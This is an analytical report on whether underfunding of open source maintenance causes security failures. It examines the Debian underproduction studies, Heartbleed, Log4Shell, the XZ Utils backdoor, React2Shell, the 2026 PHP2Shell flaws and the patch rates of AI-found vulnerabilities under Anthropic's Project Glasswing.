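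According to The Decoder, the economists used one dataset of open source code inside companies' products and another of code that visitors encounter on companies' websites, then estimated what replacing that code would cost. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) classes their method as a Constructive Cost Model, a standard way of converting the size of a program into the labour needed to write it. Writing every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so companies would then need to spend roughly 3.5 times as much as they do.

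Neither number measures the shortfall in maintenance funding. Suppose the clinic's photo component would cost $50,000 to write and 1,000 companies use it. It is worth $50,000 by the first measure and $50 million by the second, whether its maintainers are exhausted volunteers or well-paid Google staff. If a new maintainer made the code safer by deleting half of it, both values would fall. The larger figure is also unrealistic, because most of the 1,000 companies would buy a replacement from a vendor rather than write their own.

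The $7.7 billion that organisations spend on open source each year is almost twice the $4.15 billion it would cost to rewrite all the widely used packages, but much of that spending goes to new features, companies' own projects and packages that few people use. A large global total therefore doesn't mean that every important project is well funded. The PHP foundation, for example, has one full-time employee. To calculate a shortfall, an economist would need to know how much late repairs cost users and how much sooner the repairs would come with more money, and these studies measure neither.

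### Important packages with slow repairs

In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) call a software package underproduced when its quality is low relative to its importance, a definition that doesn't involve dollars. They looked for such packages in Debian, a widely used operating system whose contributors collect, test and distribute more than 20,000 open source packages.

Champion and Hill measured quality by how quickly Debian's contributors resolve reported bugs, using the history of 461,656 bugs and adjusting for severity. They included bugs that were still open, because leaving them out would make the most neglected packages look better maintained than they are. Many packages had very few bugs, and 3,857 had only one, so the statistical model moved the estimates for those packages towards Debian's overall rate. They measured importance by the number of installations among 201,484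 computers whose owners had agreed to share that information.

They then ranked all 21,902 packages twice, from 1 for the slowest repairs or fewest installations to 21,902 for the fastest or most. The underproduction score is

U = ln(importance rank / quality rank).

A package whose two ranks match scores zero. One that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality scores ln(10), or about 2.3. Because the formula uses a ratio, a package that ranks 200th for importance and 20th for quality also scores 2.3, though hardly anyone installs it. A funder should therefore look at the importance rank as well as the score.

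Champion and Hill counted a package as underproduced only if the whole 95% range of uncertainty for its score was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, about a fifth of the total, met that test. As a check, they looked at how often someone other than the responsible maintainer updated a package, which Debian's contributors regard as a warning sign. The model predicts about 0.05 such updates for a package with a score of zero and 0.5 for one with a score of five. The check is only partly independent, because popular packages with slow repairs would attract outside help anyway.

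The worst package was GNOME Power Manager, which handles tasks such as battery warnings and screen locking, and 12 of the 30 worst belonged to desktop windowing systems. Neglect of these packages matters to Debian's desktop users, but an attacker trying to break into the clinic's server would usually prefer to attack other software.

The scores are also purely relative. If Debian's contributors resolved every bug twice as fast, neither the ranks nor the number of underproduced packages would change. The study also covers people who mostly package software that others write upstream. When a Debian maintainer forwards a bug to the upstream project, Champion and Hill count it as closed, even if nobody upstream ever fixes it. Their method does detect delays in packaging, but it can miss some of the unpaid fixes that matter most here.

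Champion and Hill's results can show a funder where repairs lag behind use, but not whether the lag led to a break-in, because the data contain no attacks. Champion and Hill describe the results as correlational. Slow repairs also don't necessarily mean that a project has too few people, since some bugs are hard to fix.

Their follow-up, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), makes the link between labour and quality look weaker still. It reused the scores for 6,551 of the packages. Champion and Hill expected packages with more contributors to do better but found the opposite, and maintenance by a team brought no clear benefit. In the version of the analysis that covers the most packages, each additional person who had uploaded a new version was associated with about 23% higher odds of underproduction, and each additional year of age with about 15%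 higher odds.

This doesn't show that extra people do harm. Important packages attract more contributors, and importance also raises the underproduction score, so the two would tend to rise together even if every contributor helped. People may also join because a package is already in trouble. Gaughan, Champion and Hwang (2024), in *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages*, also report mixed results. Across 182 packages, more formal organisation was associated with more underproduction, and greater developer responsibility with less. Both follow-ups study only Debian, so neither tests the measure on another collection of software. Champion and Hill suggest that a package may do best with one dedicated maintainer who has few other packages to look after.

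## Heartbleed, Log4Shell, XZ Utils and the well-funded counterexamples

Debian's bug records don't include attacks, so the argument that unpaid maintenance leads to break-ins rests mostly on case histories. The best known are Heartbleed (2014), Log4Shell (2021) and the XZ Utils backdoor (2024). In all three cases, volunteers did most of the maintenance on components that much of the internet relied on. But it is less clear what more money would have changed, and two other disasters happened where money was plentiful.

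### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that became public on 7 April 2014, let outsiders read passwords and private keys from a server. It exposed an estimated 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

Most of OpenSSL's 11 developers donated their time. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that the project's foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before and had never taken in more than $1 million from consulting and support. The magazine counted one full-time developer, while Walden counts none. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's attention a year, for more than half a million lines of code.

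Most of the project's income came from contracts, not donations. But customers mostly paid for features they wanted, and few paid for general upkeep. The foundation also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, so it was short of qualified people as well as money. Almost 1,500 unaddressed issues had piled up by the time of Heartbleed.

According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, a German graduate student, one of the unpaid volunteers, made the mistake in 2011 and a British consultant approved the change. The flaw reached users in March 2012, two years before Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported it on 1 April 2014, but the patch came out only six days after his report.

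A 2014 post on the blog Financial Cryptography put the cost of cleaning up Heartbleed at $500 million, but its author knew of almost no losses from attacks. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wanted at least six full-time developers. Six would have cost $1.2 million a year at $200,000 each. If the $500 million estimate is roughly right, hiring them would have paid for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an event by about a quarter of a percentage point.

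It is hard to say whether paid developers would have found the flaw. A second person had reviewed the change that introduced it, and large companies with security staff used the code for two years without noticing it. OpenSSL's developers stopped recording fixes from Coverity, a tool that scans code for errors, in January 2009 and resumed a month after Heartbleed, but research that Walden cites found that such tools had trouble with flaws like this one. Other research he cites suggests that fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, could have caught it if combined with memory checks. Paid developers would plausibly have found the flaw sooner if they had spent their time on that kind of testing. Paying another person to review the original change would have been a weaker safeguard.

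OpenSSL received new funding within months of Heartbleed. The Linux Foundation responded to the bug by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, and code changes had risen from about 46 a month to nearly 170. The team deleted about a tenth of the code and began requiring review by a core member. The number of automated tests eventually rose from 42 to 152.

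The developers also fixed 91 vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2016, about 30 a year, compared with four a year before Heartbleed. Of the 91, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed, and a determined attacker could have found them. The average severity of newly reported flaws then fell from 5.6 out of 10 before Heartbleed to 4.2 in 2017–2019.

Walden compared OpenSSL only with its own past, so his figures can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of sudden fame. Fame alone would have attracted bug hunters and volunteers. Of the 554 people who contributed code after Heartbleed, 331 made a single change. In the public record of vulnerabilities, only one is credited to the paid audit. The method of discovery is listed for only sixteen flaws. All sixteen were found by fuzz testing, nine of them through a Google service, so some of the improvement came from Google's computers. Still,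 someone had to write and check 91 patches, which two developers already 1,500 issues behind could hardly have done.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a component that Java programs use to log their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 a user requested a new feature and supplied the code, and the volunteers accepted it the next day. The feature unintentionally let outsiders take control of a server. Nobody reported this for eight years, although a talk at a 2016 security conference had shown how attackers could abuse the part of Java the feature relied on.

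The main account of Log4Shell is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), written by a panel of US officials and company security experts. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience "could have" identified the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. The developers told the board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw but that an extensive audit might have found it. These judgements were made in hindsight, since a reviewer in 2013 would not have known which feature to examine.

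An engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported the Log4Shell flaw to Log4j's volunteer maintainers on 24 November 2021. They had a candidate fix by 6 December and released it on 10 December, sixteen days after the report. They released it sooner than planned because people had begun discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. The volunteers had prepared the fix in public, as open source projects often do. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suspect, but could not verify, that someone had worked out the flaw from the candidate version.

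A paid team might have saved a week or more and kept the work private, but that would have prevented little of the known harm. The board's only evidence of exploitation before the flaw became public came from two days in early December, and the company that noticed the activity thought somebody was testing the engineer's demonstration.

Installing the fix took far longer than writing it. Almost 7,000 open source projects depended on Log4j, commercial products contained it too, and nobody had a list of where it was. Researchers also found more flaws, and Log4j's developers released three more security updates before the end of December, so an administrator who kept up might have had to update the same server four times in three weeks. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 17 years of full-time work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain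 in use for "a decade or longer".

Five days after the flaw became public, the network company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts to exploit it every second. Yet by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board had not learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, and there was less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted. The board warned that no one collects reliable figures, so there may have been more successful attacks than it knew of. The best-documented burden is the work of responding to the flaw.

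The board also pointed out that users would have faced the same work if the developers had found the flaw any time before November 2021. Funding would have helped most in 2013, before any product included the feature. An audit in 2019 would have given defenders a head start over attackers, but defenders would still have had to find and update most of the vulnerable copies.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils compresses files, and on some Linux systems the program that lets administrators log in remotely loads part of its code. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for many years when, in June 2022, he told its mailing list that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for it. He also reminded readers that it was "an unpaid hobby project".

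By then someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending Collin useful patches for more than seven months. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public messages. In April 2022 another account began to complain that Collin was ignoring Tan's work, though he had already accepted four of Tan's patches. A third account told Collin he should know his limits and pass the project on. These two accounts had left no other trace online, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

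He did give Tan more control. Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) explained that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024 Tan published a version containing a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers without logging in. Tan and a helper account then lobbied Linux distributors to adopt the new version.

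Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught the backdoor while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins were about half a second slower than usual and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the backdoored version that day, less than five weeks after its release. Several fast-moving Linux distributions had shipped it, including Arch Linux and test versions of Debian and Fedora, but it had not reached the stable versions that most servers run, so there was almost no known damage. Microsoft paid Freund, but nobody had assigned him to inspect XZ Utils. Another developer, apparently unaware of the attack, had already proposed a change elsewhere in Linux that would have disabled the backdoor, but both this change and Freund's discovery could easily have come after the backdoor had reached those stable versions.

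Collin, whom Schneier (2024) called "the lone unpaid engineer in charge" in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, was exhausted, which made him easier to manipulate. The attacker, Tan, gained trust by doing for free the work that XZ Utils users had not paid for. If Collin had had a trustworthy, salaried colleague in 2021, Tan would have had much less opportunity to do this.

Money could also have made things worse. By 2023 XZ Utils had two active maintainers instead of one, so a funder who judged the project by its number of maintainers would have seen an improvement. A grant to the most productive contributor might well have gone to Tan. Collin attributed his difficulties mainly to his health, which pay might not have improved. To prevent this attack, a funder would have had to offer help before mid-2022, through someone whose identity it had checked, and preferably also pay an independent person to inspect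 each release.

### React2Shell

React, a component for building web pages, had far more paid staff. In October 2025 its core team had 21 members, including 14 from Meta and five from Vercel, a web hosting company, according to *Meta will move React to Linux Foundation to address vendor dominance fears* (2025). Meta promised a new foundation more than $3 million and dedicated engineers over five years (*Introducing the React Foundation*, 2025). The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the foundation in February with eight top-tier members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei.

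On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React that let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. It scored 10 out of 10 for severity, as Log4Shell had. According to React's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the report in a day, and a fix was written the day after. The React team then spent two days checking the fix and arranging temporary protection with hosting companies, and published the patch on 3 December. The oldest affected version, 19.0, came out in December 2024, so the flaw had been in released code for about a year.

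Unpaid labour can hardly explain a flaw in a project where nearly all of the core team had corporate employers. Pay may explain why the repair took four days while Log4j's took sixteen. Meta pays people who report flaws and had security staff available on a holiday weekend. But two projects are too few to establish that pay made the difference, and one flaw may have been easier to fix than the other.

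The faster repair did not prevent attacks. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that working attack code was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement. As of 16 December, more than 77,000 installations were still vulnerable, Microsoft had found several hundred compromised machines, and Google had seen five hacking groups linked to China targeting the flaw, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). Researchers also quickly found more flaws, as they had with Log4j. They reported two on 3 and 4 December, according to React's *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (2025), and users had to update again the following week.

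### Equifax

In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw in Struts, a component for Java websites. Volunteers maintain Struts under the same foundation as Log4j, and they had released a patch on 7 March. Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours, but nobody updated the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit records, and a later scan failed to find the vulnerable copy. The theft began in mid-May, almost ten weeks after the patch. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting cases.

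An extra million dollars for Struts in the spring of 2017 would not have protected those 147 million people. Equifax had revenue of over $3 billion a year and could have afforded to keep track of its own software. Its failure is an example of the installation gap, so it counts towards the wide measure of deferred maintenance but not the narrow one, unless a funded team would have found the flaw years earlier.

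The WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain in May 2017, also spread through a flaw that had already been patched. Microsoft's paid engineers had fixed it in Windows that March. Murphy and Stone cite evidence that many companies regularly fail to prioritise security patches, so neither organisation's behaviour was very unusual.

### What a list of famous failures hides

Jack Cable, who used to work on open source security for the US government, told CyberScoop in June 2026 that years of underinvestment are "finally starting to catch up to us" (*Open-source security is posing challenges governments can't easily solve*). The cases support this claim less than their fame suggests. The table shows how long each flaw lasted in the four components.

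| Case | Who did the maintenance | Time in released versions before the report | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Mostly volunteers | 2 years | 6 days |
| Log4Shell | Volunteers | 8 years | 16 days |
| XZ Utils | One volunteer and the attacker | Under 5 weeks | Same day, by withdrawal |
| React2Shell | Mostly company employees | 1 year | 4 days |

None of these repairs came very late, so none clearly shows a fix delayed by lack of funding. OpenSSL and Log4j lacked people to search for flaws before and after release. AI has since made that search much cheaper, so a flaw like Log4j's would probably not stay hidden for eight years today. Volunteers still need time to handle what the search finds, and famous cases are weak evidence of whether they have it, because experts drop their other work to help when a single flaw threatens everybody. A moderately serious flaw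 at number 40 in a volunteer's backlog may wait for months, and it will not become famous unless somebody exploits it on a large scale.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used component cURL, told CyberScoop that, depending on the size of the project, money doesn't always let maintainers fix flaws faster.

A list of failures also leaves out the components that didn't fail. Suppose 2,000 components are equally popular, 1,500 of them run by volunteers and 500 by paid staff, and 20 suffer a disaster. If 15 of the disasters strike volunteer projects, both groups have a failure rate of 1% and pay makes no difference. If 18 do, volunteer projects fail three times as often as paid ones, 1.2% against 0.4%. If pay caused the whole difference, paying everyone would prevent 12 of the 20 disasters, an attributable share of 60%. Most of the disasters involve unpaid maintainers in both cases, so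 a journalist who wrote about the three worst could easily tell the same story. React2Shell is a single example, so it shows that paid projects can fail badly but not how often they do.

A useful study would therefore need to compare components maintained by volunteers with components maintained by paid staff, matched by number of users, function, age and exposure to attackers. It would select them as of some past date, without regard to what happened next, and follow all of them, including those that had no incidents. Champion and Hill's Debian data also include packages that had no incidents, but don't record who was paid.

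Counting known vulnerabilities alone would mislead the study. It would make OpenSSL look much less safe once it got funding, because its known flaws rose from four a year to thirty. Walden concludes that a small number may mean that nobody is looking. Better measures would be the age of each flaw when it is reported, the time from report to patch, and whether attackers used the flaw before the patch came out. Researchers could also run the same AI search on every component in both groups, so that differences in past scrutiny mattered less.

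Even then, projects often get funding only after something has gone wrong, as OpenSSL did after Heartbleed, and this would make funding look harmful. A funder with more good applicants than grants could avoid this problem by choosing among them by lottery and tracking both winners and losers.

OpenSSL's history allows an easier but rougher test. Soon after Heartbleed, Google made its own version of the code, called BoringSSL, and the OpenBSD operating system project made another, called LibreSSL. All three projects started with the same old flaws in the same year, with different resources for finding them. They also removed different features and served different users, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of money, but it would show how quickly each one found the shared flaws.

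## The PHP flaws of 2024 to 2026

In the PHP case, unlike Heartbleed or Log4Shell, an understaffed project fixed a flaw very late. PHP's developers saw the first signs of a memory problem in 2024. They released a patch in October 2026, after researchers using AI had shown that the problem let outsiders take over servers.

### A repair that stalled

In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded it through the PHP Foundation, and the security firm Quarkslab did the work. According to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2025), Quarkslab reported 17 security issues, two of them high severity, though the foundation counted three as high.

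A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed the memory problem while fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a request ran out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could keep half-finished internal data and later treat it as valid. The developers thought an attacker might be able to exploit this, but nobody found a way, and flaws with a clear impact took priority.

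The security team developed several competing repairs, but each risked either breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The team decided by consensus and feared releasing the wrong repair. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well enough also had many other duties. Work stalled and restarted repeatedly over months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials "took no action" in 2024. That is unfair to the developers who drafted repairs, but users still had no patch.

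### Three reports in two weeks

Early attempts to use AI on PHP included a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the foundation arranged through the funding group Alpha-Omega. The foundation credits the breakthrough to later work. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open source projects. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported that the memory problem let anyone run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI separately reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August.

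According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and Wiz independently found a related flaw. After a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier request. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

If three teams can find the same problem within two weeks, an attacker with similar tools probably can too. The three reports are weaker evidence of this because they were not fully independent. Calif used OpenAI's model and worked within OpenAI's programme. The developers' failure to find an exploit in 2024 was understandable. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes Wiz's view that the attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" until AI models made it much easier. A team that sets a weakness aside because nobody can exploit it may now need to revisit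 that decision whenever a better model comes out.

From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. The patch still took 71 days to reach the public, compared with 16 for Log4j. Some of that time went to preparing hosting companies and software distributors, so the coding took less than 71 days.

### The leak

The foundation planned to release the patches on 22 October. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward to 21 October but could not publish immediately because the packages were not ready. Early that day, Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it. The foundation accused Chainguard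 of breaking the embargo and letting attackers study the fix while other users waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. PHP released the patches that afternoon, about 23 hours after the leak began.

At least one attacker had started earlier. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. That made PHP2Shell a zero-day, although the foundation said it had no evidence of successful attacks before the flaws became public. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Better secrecy might have stopped them if they stole the details, but only an earlier patch would have helped if they found the flaws independently.

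### Outages, attempts and break-ins

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October to protect them until they could install the patches (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). These shutdowns were the most visible harm the flaws caused. Nintendo suspended some services, as did Japanese banks and airlines.

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because one attacker can automatically send the same request to a huge number of servers. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attempt succeed as of 22 October. The vice-president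 of the German cyber agency said it had expected attackers to move much faster. But a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, so the difficulty of exploiting the flaw gave defenders only a little extra time.

Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker still judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. He credited the embargo, which had mostly held despite the leak, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may have ended by 4 November, when Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new multi-step exploit that was hitting servers.

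"Largely averted" therefore describes only the first ten days. Wiz expected attackers to install hidden control panels on vulnerable servers, and patching a server after a break-in does not necessarily remove what the attacker left there.

### Servers the patches may never reach

The flaws affected every version of PHP from 5.4 onwards, but the project issued patches only for version 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a malware analysis service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed end-of-life versions. Only 85,000, less than 2%, were running the latest releases available before the emergency.

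Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions that won't get a patch. This could be consistent with the 15% figure, because many servers hide their version and one address can host many websites. Cisco's security group, Talos, likewise estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch.

That estimate is a forecast and could prove too pessimistic, because some Linux distributors, including Ubuntu, patch older PHP versions themselves and may fix ones that the PHP project has abandoned. But Jardim, explaining why sites run old versions, said that if nobody has updated a site for years, probably nobody is watching it either.

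Most of this exposure counts only under the wide measure of deferred maintenance. But a faster upstream repair would have helped some of these owners. PHP 8.1 received security patches until the end of 2025, so a repair finished by then would have covered sites on that version that got no patch in October 2026. It would also have reached many servers through routine updates before AI made the flaw practical to exploit.

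### More flaws in November

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, another flaw that could let attackers run code became public. PHP scheduled the updates expected to fix it for 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), apparently describing the same flaw, reported that it would not get an emergency patch. That schedule left 27 days in which attackers could read about the flaw and users had no official fix.

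The November release fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical (Seyfferth, 2026, *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken*). One of the seven came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Ten weeks of top-priority work had left this gap, and administrators who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

The wait was less dangerous than the word "critical" suggests. *Alert*, a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, says the critical flaws required an unusual setup or non-default settings (Paločková, 2026). *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases* adds that default installations of WordPress and Joomla, two popular systems for building websites, were not exposed (Taylor, 2026). An emergency release would have protected relatively few sites and forced many administrators to drop other work.

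### What money alone would have changed

The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames it partly on how the security team made decisions and partly on a shortage of resources. The foundation also asks companies for money in the same statement, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage. Its admission about the decision process is more credible because it doesn't help with fundraising.

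The audit grant paid for finding flaws, but there was no comparable budget for fixing a difficult one. Some of the work was paid, since the developer who noticed the problem was a contractor. But PHP needed more time from the few people who understood its memory management. A funder could have freed some of their time by paying others to take over their routine duties. Training new experts would have taken longer. OpenSSL had a similar shortage of qualified people before Heartbleed.

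Money could also have made the decision easier. The team feared breaking third-party add-ons, and paid developers could have tested each possible fix on the most popular ones or helped add-on authors adapt. Paying for a longer attempt to exploit the flaw would have been less certain to succeed in 2024, given how hard Wiz thinks this was without newer AI models.

But a bigger budget would not have changed the consensus rule, and more developers might have made agreement harder. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions, a change that costs almost nothing.

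Underfunding's attributable share of the delay depends on how the two causes combined. If the repair stalled only because the team was both short of time and unable to agree, money alone would have prevented the delay, and all of it counts towards that share. If either cause was enough to stall the repair by itself, extra money would have achieved nothing until the team changed how it made decisions, so the share is zero even though PHP was underfunded. The foundation's account is compatible with both possibilities.

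The events of August 2026 don't settle the question, because the team received a working exploit when it also had more paid help. The foundation had set up a new security team in May and hired another developer in July, but the repair became the top priority only when Calif and OpenAI sent their report on 11 August. It looks as if the exploit ended the indecision and the funding then let people act quickly, but the evidence is weak because the new staff had only recently started and had many other reports to sort.

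### What later funding bought

The foundation says it could not have assigned several people to the repair full time without its funding. They eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, partly to coordinate with hosting companies and researchers. Volunteers with other jobs could hardly have kept this up for ten weeks.

It also paid for people to handle the rest of the queue. The Ecosystem Security Team, created in May 2026, helps PHP's own security team sort reports and strengthen the code. Volker Dusch works on AI security and on communication between the two teams. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to investigate and fix reported flaws, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP harder to attack. The foundation is still small. Besides its one full-time employee, it has 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to The Express Tribune. PHP receives nearly twice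 as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of contributors has not doubled.

Between 1 July and 14 October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, were not vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). That is about eight a week in total, and a backlog remained. Without figures for an earlier period, we can't tell how much faster the paid staff made this work.

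Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service, helps the team test whether a reported attack works and group reports with the same cause. People who know the code still make every decision and write or review every patch. Daubois says ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

Public vulnerability records show what some of the paid developers worked on. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)*, an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, credits one foundation developer with analysing the flaw and another with reviewing the repair. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17543 (GCVE-0-2026-17543)* names Daubois as the analyst of a different flaw. A shortage of people to confirm reports and review patches delays repairs, so at least some of the money funded work that needed it.

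The foundation also says its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw if a difficult choice was holding up its repair. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has drawn on the PHP case for a five-stage disclosure plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

Much of the software written in PHP has no such staff. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), which the Ecosystem Security Team wrote for other projects, includes a model reply to someone who reports a flaw, with the sentence "I maintain this project in my spare time". The guide suggests asking for up to two weeks for a first assessment.

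## How many flaws found by AI get fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides a much larger record than PHP alone of what happens to flaws that AI finds. The company launched it on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%.

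### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts flaws at each stage. The table compares the dashboard's November counts with those Anthropic (2026) gave on 22 May. The definitions follow Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Meaning | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A possible flaw that a Claude model has produced and nobody has yet checked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
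| Reviewed | An outside security firm has tried to reproduce it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | The firm judged it real, even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer may decline to fix it | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | The maintainer has received a checked report | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | Anthropic sent it directly, often at the maintainer's request | 1,129 | 3,225 |
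| Acknowledged | The maintainer has replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | A patch has appeared since the report, whether or not users have installed it | 97 | 629 |

About 87% of the November candidates had not reached a maintainer. Most of that delay occurs before any volunteer is involved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes it to the company's limited capacity to check findings, even with six security firms helping. Up to 4,100 findings had passed review but had not been sent to a maintainer. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the real ones. A shortage of labour among maintainers also delays reports, because Anthropic agrees a pace with them before sending many findings to one project, and by May some had asked it to slow down.

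Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and about 23 a week were patched. The pace of patching hardly changed, at roughly 24 a week until late August and 21 a week afterwards, but the share of reports without a reply rose from 9% to 29%. One would expect both trends if maintainers' time were the limit.

Many of the reports are recent, but that only partly explains the low patch rate. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 reports sent by then would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably false or duplicates, and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. Nine of the first 97 patches came without a public advisory, according to figures in a message archived by Openwall.

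Not all of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch are left to unpaid maintainers. The dashboard doesn't record who is paid, and its projects range from small components to ClamAV, an antivirus program run by Cisco.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

Critics of Glasswing most often quote 217 fixes rather than 629. The lower number comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He used the ledger, a separate part of Anthropic's site. Each entry in it starts as a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the details of a finding. Anthropic can publish the hash immediately without helping attackers, and anyone can later check the published details against it.

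On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down as follows: 4,866 were reported but not marked fixed, 217 were fixed, 193 were not yet reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. Garrity wrote that 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings looked like "a staggering failure". He also noted that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates since his September analysis but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

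KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, objects that Garrity took the smaller of two counts. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw that has been patched, and only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The counts already differed in late August, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, as Garrity (2026) himself pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in the following ten weeks, rather than the 15 recorded in the ledger. The ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and withholds technical details for 45 days after a patch.

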